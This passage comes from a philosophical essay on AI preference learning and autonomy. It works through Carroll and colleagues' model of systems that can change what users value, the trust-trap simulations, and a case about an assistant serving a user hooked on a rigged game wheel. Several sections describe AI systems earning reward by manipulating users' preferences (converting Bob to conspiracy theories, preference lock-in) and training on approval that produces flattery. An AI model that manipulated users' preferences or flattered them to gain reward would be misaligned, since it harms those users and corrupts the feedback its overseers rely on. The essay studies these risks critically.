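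The state can still act on the injustice itself by giving people better options before their preferences adapt to bad ones. Khader would want outsiders to first work out with the women what a better life would be for them. In the hungry woman's village, this might mean making sure women had their own money and there was enough food for everyone. Women who had only been making the best of things would probably soon eat more. Others might not, but a year would be too short to conclude that they had freely preferred hunger all along, since even the taste for a familiar brand can take decades to fade.

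## AI systems that learn preferences they can also change

The fox in the fable could have become content either by reaching the grapes or by ceasing to want them. An AI system trained to satisfy people's preferences can likewise score highly either by giving people what they want or by changing them so that they want something easier to provide. It can learn to change people without anyone planning it. If people rate the system more highly after it has changed them, training will tend to reinforce whatever behaviour changed them.

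### How preference learning works

Developers can't write down everything that makes an answer good, so they train chatbots on people's judgments. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably the most common approach. It usually has three steps:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Many people do this many times.
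2. Developers fit a reward function to these choices. It gives any answer a numerical score, including answers that nobody has compared.
3. Developers train the chatbot by trial and error to write answers that score highly.

The second step needs an assumption about how scores lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which *r* is an answer's score:

*P*(a person picks A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))]

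If the two answers have equal scores, people pick each half the time. If A scores one point higher, they pick it about 73% of the time. Developers look for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable. Recommendation feeds often use clicks or viewing time as the reward, without any comparisons.

Critics dispute the assumptions behind each part of this method. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences adequately represent human values. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) points out that the method also assumes people's behaviour reflects their true interests, which is doubtful when someone watches videos until two in the morning and regrets it.

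Another assumption is that people's preferences stay fixed whatever the system does. A thermostat is safe to leave alone partly because it can't affect what temperature people find comfortable. If it could persuade a family to enjoy 14 degrees, and its makers rewarded it for comfort and low fuel bills, it would score well by persuading them. A single reward function can't represent this change in preference, because it gives a house at 14 degrees the same score before and after.

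A change of preference raises a problem even without any persuasion. Suppose a woman with health problems tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and a month later asks it to order a burger. The assistant can satisfy her earlier preference or her current one, but not both. If developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health, so that she enjoys the burger and never repeats the first instruction.

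### A model in which people change

Researchers usually describe such training with a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a system can take, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. The system looks for a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

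Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended this into a dynamic-reward model, which has five parts:

- *s* is the state of the world.
- θ is the person's evaluative state, which covers everything in their mind that affects how they would score what happens.
- *a* is the system's action.
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to a new state of the world *s*′ and a new evaluative state θ′.
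- *R*(θ, *x*) is the score that the person would give to a step *x* if they were in evaluative state θ. A step consists of a state, an action and the state that follows.

The same step can therefore have several scores. A man can judge while sober what he did while drunk, or judge while drunk what he did while sober, and the model represents both judgments.

An evaluative state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards can't reliably separate them. Some changes in evaluative state are therefore only changes in factual belief, like Tom's when his sister lied to him about his heart. The model doesn't distinguish these from other changes, so results about influence on θ aren't always about influence on what people value.

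Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every evaluative state the person could reach. Someone then has to choose which state the system should serve, a choice that hardly matters when one policy is best according to all of them.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's first example, Bob has ordinary opinions. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him with ordinary opinions or returns him to them. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows:

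| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Ordinary Bob's scores apply even to times when he would be a conspiracist, since he would want the system to stop showing him conspiracies then too. Over three steps, he gives 30 to a policy of always doing nothing and −300 to a policy of always showing conspiracies. Conspiracist Bob gives them −300 and 300. The situation is normatively ambiguous because the two rank the policies in opposite order.

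Now suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, in which whoever Bob is at each step scores that step. Bob starts with ordinary opinions, so the first exposure costs 100 and later ones earn 100:

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, and one that plans three steps ahead converts him. No mixture of the two actions does better at any of these horizons. Compared with doing nothing, the first exposure loses 110 points and each later one gains 90, so the advantage of conversion over *h* steps is 90(*h* − 1) − 110, which is positive from the third step onwards.

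Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two evaluative states and cannot return from the second to the first. If changing the person would raise their long-run average score by any fixed amount, then changing them is optimal over a long enough horizon. The gains eventually outweigh any initial loss, because the loss occurs only once and the gains continue.

They say that an objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every optimal policy makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition doesn't require anyone to intend the influence, so it applies easily to Sharely, the invented social network whose owners trained an algorithm to get clicks. The calculation shows what such training would reward in a system with the power to change people's evaluations, not that any real system has that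 power. Experiments have found no chatbot that can transform an adult in one step.

The argument that converting Bob is fine because he ends up enjoying himself more assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. In another of the paper's examples, a person normally scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they score being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Both versions would rather the system left them alone. Yet to maximise real-time reward, the system should influence them at every step except the last, because the influenced version scores both actions higher. Making someone more cheerful may be good for them, but it is odd to call it satisfying their preferences when both versions would rather it stopped.

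### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. In the formulas below, *xₜ* is what happens at step *t*, θₜ is the person's evaluative state at that step, θ₀ and θₕ are their first and last evaluative states, and Σ adds the scores for all steps. Under each objective, the system maximises the expected total.

| Objective | Formula | Intuition | How it fails |
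|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *R*(θₜ, *xₜ*) | The person living through a moment should judge it. | It can pay to turn people into someone who gives higher scores. |
| Final reward | Σ *R*(θₕ, *xₜ*) | People judge best in hindsight. | The system can produce its own judge. |
| Initial reward | Σ *R*(θ₀, *xₜ*) | If later changes don't count, there is no reason to cause them. | It locks in the first preferences, and can still change people in order to satisfy them. |
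| Natural shifts reward | Σ *R*(θ′ₜ, *xₜ*), averaged over the states θ′ₜ the person might have been in without the system | People should be free to develop as they would have anyway. | It ignores improvements the system could help with, and can still cause harmful changes. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *R*(θₜ, *xₜ*), using only policies that leave the development of θ as it would have been | Once influence is impossible, the present self can judge safely. | It may permit little except doing nothing. |
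| Myopic reward | *R*(θₜ, *xₜ*) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future won't invest in changing people. | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable. |
| Privileged reward | Σ *R*(θ\*, *xₜ*) for one chosen θ\* | One evaluative state is the right one. | Someone must decide which, and satisfying it can still change the person. |
| Pareto rule | For every θ, Σ *R*(θ, *xₜ*) must be at least as high as with inaction. No other policy that passes may be better for one θ and worse for none. | No version of the person should lose out because the system exists. | One dissenting version can block everything but inaction. |

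Using initial reward prevents what happened to Bob if he starts with ordinary opinions. If he is already a conspiracist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracies. If he drifts back to ordinary opinions and asks it to stop, the best policy by his initial reward is to convert him again, which is called preference lock-in. Similarly, if a man approves of his unhealthy habits of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot, it could encourage habits that he would otherwise have come to question. Asking people about their preferences again every year may not help, because a man whom the system has kept as a conspiracist will say that he wants more conspiracies.

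Serving someone's original preferences can mean changing them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. To maximise initial reward, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him at it, although he would by then score every step at −10. One could defend making him a poet, since Derek said from the start that poetry mattered more to him than happiness. It is harder to defend keeping him at it for good once he has lost the ambition. Real-time reward would leave Derek alone, so it gives a better result for him than initial reward does, even though it fails Bob.

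Final reward limits influence the least. With a horizon of a single step, showing Bob conspiracies earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10, because Bob judges the result after the system has changed him, and ordinary Bob's objection is not counted. Carroll and colleagues think that standard chatbot training resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it, so an answer may win by flattering them or hiding a weakness. The resemblance is loose, since it depends on treating each word as a step that might change the reader's mind, and the change may not outlast the comparison. But it helps explain why training on approval can produce flattery that no developer wanted.

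Natural shifts reward avoids the crudest lock-in because its standard of judgment changes as the person would have changed without the system. A girl's assistant wouldn't hold her at eighteen to what she liked at twelve. However, Derek would have kept his ambition without the system, so this objective also makes him a poet. And if a man would have stayed prejudiced without the system, his prejudice remains the standard for everything the system does.

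### A rule that usually permits nothing

The Pareto rule allows some influence. In the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, the system could talk Taylor into either career or leave Taylor undecided. After taking up either career, Taylor would prefer it to the other, but would still agree with undecided Taylor that remaining undecided is the worst result. The system may therefore encourage either choice.

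Such agreement is rare. Ordinary Bob loses whenever the system shows him conspiracies, so the rule permits only inaction. Every version of a person has a veto, including versions that would exist only if the system had behaved badly. If the system could also show Bob good journalism, ordinary Bob might welcome it, but conspiracist Bob might prefer nothing at all, and his veto would stop the system from helping the Bob who actually exists.

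The rule also assumes that a system can do nothing, but a feed has to show something, just as a canteen has to put something at eye level. In one example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, but admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. If the designers had picked a different default, the same policy could get a different result on the test while treating the user the same way.

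### Looking further ahead or less far

Short planning horizons prevent some kinds of influence but can encourage others. Bob was safe from systems that planned only one or two steps ahead. A system with a short horizon can't carry out a plan that takes longer, and it has less time to make up any reward it loses while changing someone. But some influence brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, and one that looks further may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon can make slower strategies worthwhile, such as building a habit that keeps people coming back.

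There may be no simple threshold beyond which a longer horizon makes influence the better policy. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 at every step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step and eventually becoming negative. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who cut the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to make the system safer would therefore make influence the better policy.

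It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. Suppose it chooses each video by predicting how long the whole session will last. It makes only one choice at a time, but if its owners keep retraining it on the sessions it produces, under fairly mild assumptions it will eventually choose as though it had planned the whole session.

Shirali instead considers how far ahead the user looks. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Once the singer's songs start playing, she listens for longer, and the platform earns more. Suppose she listens for 30 minutes on average when the platform offers the singer and 10 when it offers calm music. To make calm music the more profitable offer, she must refuse the singer more than two-thirds of the time, even when she would have enjoyed a song. This is worthwhile for her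 only if she looks far enough ahead. Otherwise, Shirali argues, the algorithm in effect aligns her with its own objective.

His model assumes that her preferences stay the same throughout a session, so the algorithm doesn't change them. But it does show that an outsider could easily mistake her listening history for growing devotion to the singer, when she had merely given up trying to train the software.

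### Corruption or education

Carroll and colleagues also describe a tired woman scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she would be tired again.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions change her evaluations just as they change his. Any objective that depends only on the numbers must therefore recommend the same thing in both cases. If it protects Bob, it leaves the woman on the sofa, and if it gets her to exercise, it makes Bob a conspiracy theorist. Many people would want a system to protect Bob and still get her to exercise. One can doubt that the trainer should get her to exercise, since a tired adult may have every right to be left in peace.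 But the same numbers would also fit other cases, such as a boy who hates reading until a teacher gets him through his first novel.

Kanwal and Tran emphasise how much ordinary life depends on deliberately changing people's preferences. Schools try to make children care about fairness, and public health campaigns try to make people want fewer cigarettes. Hardly anyone thinks a good teacher should follow the Pareto rule when teaching seven-year-olds.

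An obvious objection is that the numbers omit important facts, such as that Bob's new opinions are false, that the benefits of exercise are real, and that a teacher may answer questions whereas a feed may just repeat itself. A richer model could include these facts, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description. Their argument shows that a system can't distinguish corruption from education using only people's scores and how those scores change, which is roughly the information preference learning provides. A formal theory that used more information might be able to, but somebody would have to decide which further facts count.

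Theories of autonomy try to say what those facts are. On an endorsement theory, the two cases remain alike if conspiracist Bob is as wholehearted as the woman after her run. On a historical theory, whether they differ depends on how each person changed. In Christman's version, it depends on whether Bob would feel alienated from his new opinions if he understood how he came to have them, which the scores don't show. The model can't directly express meta-preferences about what kind of person to become, because people in it score steps, not changes in their own evaluative states. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such meta-preferences, which would let ordinary Bob object to the conversion itself, but conspiracist Bob might approve of it just as strongly.

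### The case against freezing present values

There are several arguments from 2026 against having AI systems learn people's preferences once and hold to them, though this may seem safest if nobody can say which changes in preferences are legitimate.

Kanwal and Tran argue that a person has no single set of present preferences to hold to, because their momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of their identity, and abstract values can conflict. A man may want a drink, intend to be fit for a race, think of himself as a reliable father, and value loyalty to the friends who are buying the drinks. People can also rank two options differently depending on whether they have to choose between them or put a price on each. A system that froze his preferences would therefore be freezing only the answers he gave to a particular set of questions.

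Tomašev and colleagues use a mathematical model to examine what happens to people whose assistants keep pulling them towards their earlier values. Each user's values move towards those that currently work best in society, at a rate *w*. The assistant keeps a running estimate of the user's values, which it updates at a rate λ, and pulls the user towards that estimate with strength α. If the best values change at a steady speed, a single user with an assistant ends up behind them by this many steps:

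lag = (α + λ) / (λ*w*)

With the default settings of their simulations (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone with no assistant. If the pull is five times as strong, the lag rises to 120 steps. If the assistant instead updates its estimate five times as fast, the lag falls to 24. Tomašev and colleagues prove that in this model a stronger pull always leaves the user and the assistant further behind.

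Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in society. Users with a weak pull from their assistants adapted quickly after a bad start, while those with a strong pull remained stuck. The stuck users kept using their assistants heavily because people in the model trust an assistant that agrees with them, and theirs did, although both were out of date. The researchers call this a trust trap and show that a flattering assistant makes it harder to escape.

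The result about lag is less impressive than it looks, because the model assumes most of it. In the model, the assistant can only pull people towards the past, and society's current values are always the ones worth having. But in a country sliding into persecution, people who lagged 40 steps behind might have the best values. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, and they make no claim about which values are right. The trust trap is a more convincing warning, because it doesn't depend on society being right. People who judge an assistant by whether it agrees with them will find it hard to notice a mistake they share with it.

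They add an argument from the philosopher L. A. Paul, who holds that some experiences change people in ways they can't foresee, as some new parents report. An assistant that always steered people by their present values might keep them from experiences that would lead them to value new things. This seems right, but the assistant would still need a way to decide which experiences to encourage, since joining a cult can also change people in ways they couldn't foresee.

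Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. That may be a sensible compromise for a woman deciding by herself whether to have a child. It is riskier as an instruction to an assistant that can influence what she comes to value. If the assistant gives much weight to how satisfied her future self will be, it again has an incentive to make her easy to please.

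## Which preferences an AI system should learn

Suppose Leah downloads a free puzzle game. Players can spin a wheel for extra lives, and the makers charge for more spins. They have set the wheel to stop just short of the big prize far more often than it would by chance, and they send notifications at the times when she usually gives in. Leah had never cared for gambling, but six months later she thinks about the wheel at work and spends £60 a month on it. She then asks a general-purpose AI assistant to find her more games like this one.

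The assistant has to answer Leah tonight, and its developers have to decide what it should learn from her request. If it learns that she likes gambling-like games, it may suggest them when she asks how to pass a train journey or what to do with a tax refund. A craving that one company produced would then determine what another company's software suggests to her.

### What the theories of autonomy imply

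A theory of autonomy says whether a preference is Leah's own, which isn't yet advice to an assistant. To get advice, we have to add that assistants should serve people's own preferences ahead of any others. The main approaches then recommend the following:

| Approach | If Leah wishes she didn't want the games | If Leah is happy to want them |
|---|---|---|
| Follow reflective endorsement | Help her resist. | Find more games. |
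| Discount preferences with a bad history | Give the craving little weight. | Give it little weight if the app produced it in the wrong way. |
| Protect the capacity to revise | Help her stop. | Find games, but leave out any that would make it harder for her to stop. |
| Obey the present choice | Find more games. | Find more games. |

An assistant that follows endorsement would ask Leah whether she is glad to want these games. If she wants to be rid of the craving, she resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and the assistant should help her resist it. If she is glad, the assistant should find her more games, even if the app also taught her to be glad. Many people would give neither answer. Leah may say that everyone wastes money on something, and on Frankfurt's later view even this resigned acceptance makes the craving hers.

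An assistant that discounts preferences with bad histories would need to know more. On Christman's later theory, it matters whether Leah would disown the craving if she learned how the makers had set the wheel. On Mele's, it matters whether they bypassed her judgment and left her unable to shed the craving. But neither theory settles how much weight a craving deserves if it isn't hers. For example, if kidnappers starve a man, his hunger is a strong reason to feed him even though he didn't choose it.

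To protect Leah's ability to revise her preferences, an AI system has to consider how more games would affect her. One more puzzle game probably won't stop her from thinking clearly about how she spends her evenings, but a game with a better-designed wheel might. On this approach, a player who enjoys the games but couldn't stop if she lost her job is more worrying than one who regrets playing but could stop.

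An assistant that obeys Leah's present choice in effect applies no theory of autonomy. It needs no information about her mind or past, and if she asks it tomorrow to block every such game, it will do that too. This is the only approach under which the assistant would feed a craving Leah hates, so the approaches disagree most about users who are content with their cravings.

### Looking behind the clicks

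Brown (2026) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommendation feeds frustrate people's second-order desires because the feeds learn mostly from behaviour, without asking people what they want. A simplified scoring formula that Brown quotes gives the probability that a user will share a post ten times the weight of the probability that they will like it. The formula deducts points for clickbait but has no term for whether users want to be the sort of people who click. Leah's midnight spins would be as ambiguous to a feed as a twelve-second stop at a video, which may mean that the user is enjoying it, hating it or talking to someone instead of watching.

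People's phone use can differ a good deal from what they would choose in advance. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) let people set limits on their own screen time that they couldn't easily override. With no incentive to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. A system trained only on these people's earlier behaviour would have counted those 22 minutes as time they wanted to spend on their phones.

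Brown proposes that platforms ask people what they want to see, let them add filters from outside organisations, or let them talk to the recommender. One objection is that users mostly ignore the controls they already have, though this may be because controls such as a "See fewer posts like this" button do too little. Another is that people who specify everything in advance may learn less about themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes, which she might never have requested. Brown's solution is for systems to tell people who they seem to resemble and then ask what they want. If it has the evidence, Leah's assistant could tell her that people who play as she does often spend more than they planned, and ask whether she still wants similar games.

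Her answer may be shallow. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems use "thick" models of value, which record why something matters to a person and keep values separate from addictions and fads. When someone asks for help with healthy living, for example, the assistant should find out whether they care about enjoying exercise or about their blood tests. On one version of this approach, a person's values are the things they pay attention to when making a meaningful choice, excluding anything that matters only as a means to something else. An interview might reveal that Leah wants to switch off after work and likes chatting to the other players. Neither requires a wheel, so the assistant could suggest a cooperative puzzle game without one.

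Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues tried such interviews to ask how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted it to quote the Bible against abortion, but after talking to an AI interviewer, they focused on things like whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants also judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair. This is encouraging about the procedure, but it doesn't show that an assistant using the results would treat Leah well. Edelman and colleagues also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

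The main objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues criticise economists who "launder" preferences by correcting them for bias or ignorance, because deciding what counts as full information requires an outside judgment about how people should live. Their own approach needs such judgments too. Suppose Leah says the thrill of nearly winning is part of a good life, as a climber might say of danger. The interviewer must either accept a craving as a value or overrule her. Edelman and colleagues can reply that Leah could at least inspect and dispute their model of her values. A click-based system also favours some of her desires over others, but it doesn't show her which ones.

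### Limits on how a system may change people

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argued in 2022 that recommender systems must take account of people's meta-preferences about how their preferences may change to avoid manipulating them. Leah might be happy for an assistant to give her a taste for chess, but not a stronger taste for paying to spin a wheel. She could say this without first deciding which of her present desires are really hers.

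Kanwal and Tran turn the idea into mathematical constraints. One of them, bounded influence, compares a person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with what they would be under a baseline policy π₀. If θₜ stands for her preferences at time *t*, *d* for a measure of distance and E for an average over what might happen, then:

gap at time *t* = *d*(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

The gaps must not add up to more than a fixed budget, and no single gap may exceed a second limit.

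Suppose Leah's craving, on a scale from 0 to 10, is now 5 and would stay there under the baseline. An assistant that supplied better and better wheels might raise it to 6, 7, 8 and 9 over four weeks. The gaps from the baseline are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, so a budget of 6 would forbid this. But the budget would also forbid an assistant from helping her recover, because lowering the craving to 4, 3, 2 and 1 would produce the same gaps.

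Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention doesn't work for addiction, and suggest that in education, for instance, the baseline might be a human tutor. For Leah, it might be a good counsellor. The counsellor's help would then use none of the budget, but whoever chose that baseline would already have decided that she ought to recover.

The second limit also does less than they intend. They describe it as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula only restricts how far Leah is from the baseline at any moment. With a limit of 4, an assistant could take her from 5 to 9 in one week. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each week's gap with the previous one.

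Another of their constraints suits Leah's case better. A system must not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate, and it may correct them where the evidence is good. If Leah thinks a run of near misses means a prize is coming, the assistant can tell her how the makers set the wheel. She may then lose interest, in which case the craving depended partly on a mistake. If she doesn't, the assistant has still given her information to reason with.

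### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow norms appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those norms. Bartenders already work roughly like this. They serve an adult a beer without asking where the taste for it came from, but they don't refill the glass uninvited, and they stop serving someone who is very drunk. An assistant's norms might similarly require it to find legal games on request, state what they cost, respect any spending limit the user has set and never try to strengthen a compulsion.

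This avoids most of the guesswork about Leah's mind, but people may not agree on the norms. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when a survey asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. Some people wanted guardrails and others rejected them. The answers averaged only 40 words, so someone who didn't mention a value doesn't necessarily oppose it, but brevity is a less likely explanation for the conflict over guardrails.

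Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that people often distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do when asked. The paired comparisons used in chatbot training can't capture this distinction. The distinction fits the bartender's norms and suggests that people who disagree about what an assistant should offer Leah unprompted might still agree about what it should do when she asks.

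### Questions, advice and practice

Both Koralus and Cass Sunstein, one of the inventors of nudging, want AI systems to help people make better decisions. Koralus takes the philosophy tutor as a model. A good tutor makes sure students have considered the main questions before they settle on a view, without trying to convert them to one. The aim is a judgment that would survive an appropriate range of questions, whether or not the person ever works through them all. For example, a hungry man in a hurry might order fish from a good restaurant nearby, the same choice he would have made after an hour's thought. But if the delivery app shows him a banner about today's most popular dishes, he may order one out of a fear of missing out that he would dismiss on reflection.

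Leah's assistant might ask what she enjoys about the wheel, and whether she would have agreed six months ago to spend £360 on it. Koralus thinks that if such questions change her mind, the new judgment is her own, even though somebody else asked them. But questions can also push her. The delivery app's banner could be phrased as a question, and an assistant could ask Leah whether she wants to waste her life. A tutor's own opinion also affects which questions the tutor asks. Koralus therefore requires that the system itself seek the truth, but Leah can't easily check whether it does.

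Questions may also fail to change the craving. Leah could answer them all sensibly and still want to spin the wheel, just as Ruth knew her neighbour's spaniel was harmless and still panicked. In that case Leah needs practical help, such as a block on payments after ten at night, more than she needs questions.

In *Brave New World? Human Welfare and Paternalistic AI*, Sunstein (2025) describes "choice engines", which ask people about themselves and then recommend what to choose. A laptop buyer might say that she wants to pay less than $1,200 and needs eight hours of battery life, and the engine would rank options as good, better and best. Choice engines could also correct for present bias, which is giving the future too little weight. In a study that Sunstein cites, car buyers gave a dollar of future fuel costs only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the car's price, even after a reasonable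 discount for the delay.

Sunstein supports using AI because people differ. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks, for example, have less effect on people with self-control problems than on others. A choice engine could help Leah and leave contented players alone. An engine that only lists games that suit her needn't be paternalistic. A moderately paternalistic one might ask whether she was sure and make her click several times to reach a game with paid spins, and a highly paternalistic one would hide those games from her. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that choice engines can preserve people's autonomy while helping them overcome their biases, but he wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

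Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that a person can keep every option and still lose autonomy. A choice engine recommends what she would choose if she were informed and unbiased, so whoever designs the engine decides what counts as a bias. As she accepts its advice, her preferences come to match its model of her, and to her this feels like self-improvement. She also gets less practice at judging for herself, so she has more and more reason to defer to it.

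Some evidence supports the worry about practice. The Cosmos Institute cites a study by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which school pupils using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss, which favours Koralus's tutor over an engine that announces the best option. But people don't need to practise every kind of decision. Someone who lets an engine choose her car insurance may have more energy to think about whether to change career.

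Another problem, according to Koralus, is that if each person receives different nudges, people can't compare what happened to them, which makes it harder to hold the nudgers to account. Koralus also asks who would willingly buy an assistant that confronted them with warnings they disliked, and suspects that such a system would make sense only under central control. Few people would want gruesome pictures from their own assistant, but most people in the screen-time experiment accepted restraints they could set themselves. This suggests that people object mainly to restraints somebody else chooses, an objection that wouldn't apply if Leah asked for the extra clicks herself.

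### What the assistant cannot see

Nearly all of these proposals need information that is hard to get. The assistant didn't watch Leah's craving develop. Her bank statements would look the same if she had loved fruit machines since she was eighteen, and she may not remember when she began to care about the wheel.

The best reply is that an assistant can know a lot about an app without knowing much about Leah. The app's makers have records showing which version of the wheel made people spend more, and regulators could require them to publish those records. An assistant that knew the wheel was rigged would have reason to doubt that a user's spending reflected what she valued, although it couldn't tell whether she was an exception. It could also look for current signs of trouble, such as repeated failed attempts to stop, which matter on most theories regardless of how the craving began.

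A related difficulty is that no version of Leah is free of influence. Without the app, she might have spent her evenings on a television series whose makers also wanted to keep her watching. But we can find out what the app does without knowing what Leah would be like if nothing had influenced her. A drug trial can show that a pill makes people gain weight without establishing what anyone would weigh if food advertising didn't exist. If a company randomly gave some players a fair wheel and others the rigged one, the difference in how often they later tried and failed to stop would be good evidence of harm. The trial would measure only average effects. Somebody would also have to judge that failing to stop is bad, though hardly anyone disputes that.

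Endorsement is easier to observe, because the assistant can ask, but other people can engineer it too. In a 2013 study by Scott Halpern and colleagues, seriously ill patients filled in forms about their future care. When the form had comfort care already ticked, 77% chose it, compared with only 43% when life extension was ticked. The researchers then told the patients about the defaults and let them choose again, and only two of 132 changed their answers. The patients may have had no settled preference before, and may really have come to hold the one they chose. Either way, telling people how they came to a preference and seeing whether they keep it isn't a very sensitive test.

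One could instead treat endorsement as better evidence when it goes against the interests of whoever might have engineered it. The app's makers gain if Leah says she is happy with her craving, so her saying so proves little. Her saying she hates it would be more convincing, because they gain nothing from that. But companies aren't the only ones who shape what people want to want. A young man whose church has taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to men may ask an assistant to help him stop feeling it. In his case, the second-order desire has the troubling history. An assistant should therefore consider who had a stake in a preference at either level.

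### Taking Leah at her word

Anyone who filters preferences risks treating adults like children. Imagine a retired man who spends £60 a month on online bingo because it is cheerful and his friends play. To an assistant, he may look just like Leah. If it discounts his preference, it insults him and spoils his evenings, and he may never find out why it keeps suggesting other games. Such mistakes probably wouldn't affect everyone equally, because people are quick to see compulsion in pleasures they don't share. Designers are unlikely to build an assistant that discounts a banker's preference for opera, even if he spends the same amount on it.

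Filtering also gives power to whoever runs the filter. Berlin warned about rulers who claim to serve people's truer selves, and a company could make the same claim about its products. If an assistant may disregard what Leah says, she loses her simplest way to correct its mistakes about her. Whatever produced the craving, the evening and the money are hers, so she keeps what Enoch calls sovereignty over them. She may also need to make the decision herself, and perhaps regret it, to learn what she thinks of such games. If the assistant refuses to help, she can still find them in an app store, but she won't be told the odds there.

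These are strong reasons to do what people ask, but much weaker reasons to learn from everything they do. Leah made her request to the assistant and can take it back, whereas her midnight spins result from a wheel that somebody designed to produce them. A system that treats the spins as her preference isn't relying on what she told it. It also can't accept all her preferences at once if she resolved last month to spend less and wants to spend more tonight. Giving priority to tonight's wish also filters her preferences, though people notice this less.

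The paternalism objection therefore applies most strongly to refusing Leah's request and least to not promoting what she hasn't asked for. A librarian who lends a gambling novel without comment respects the reader, and isn't being paternalistic by not sending another one every week. So an assistant should need very little evidence to answer a request, but much more to treat a craving as a standing goal. Christman's and Mele's questions about a preference's history are more useful for choosing standing goals, because a mistake there harms the user less. If the assistant wrongly doubts the retired man's love of bingo, he can still ask for it.

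On this view, the assistant should find Leah some games. It should say which ones charge for spins, tell her once how the makers set her current wheel, and offer to set a spending limit. It shouldn't suggest such games on other evenings unless she says she wants it to, and its developers shouldn't reward it for the time or money she spends on them.

If Leah had asked the assistant last month to keep her away from paid spins, and had agreed then to a delay, it should remind her of that request and wait until morning. This gives some weight to both of her wishes without deciding which one reflects the real Leah. If she still wants the games in the morning, the assistant should find them.
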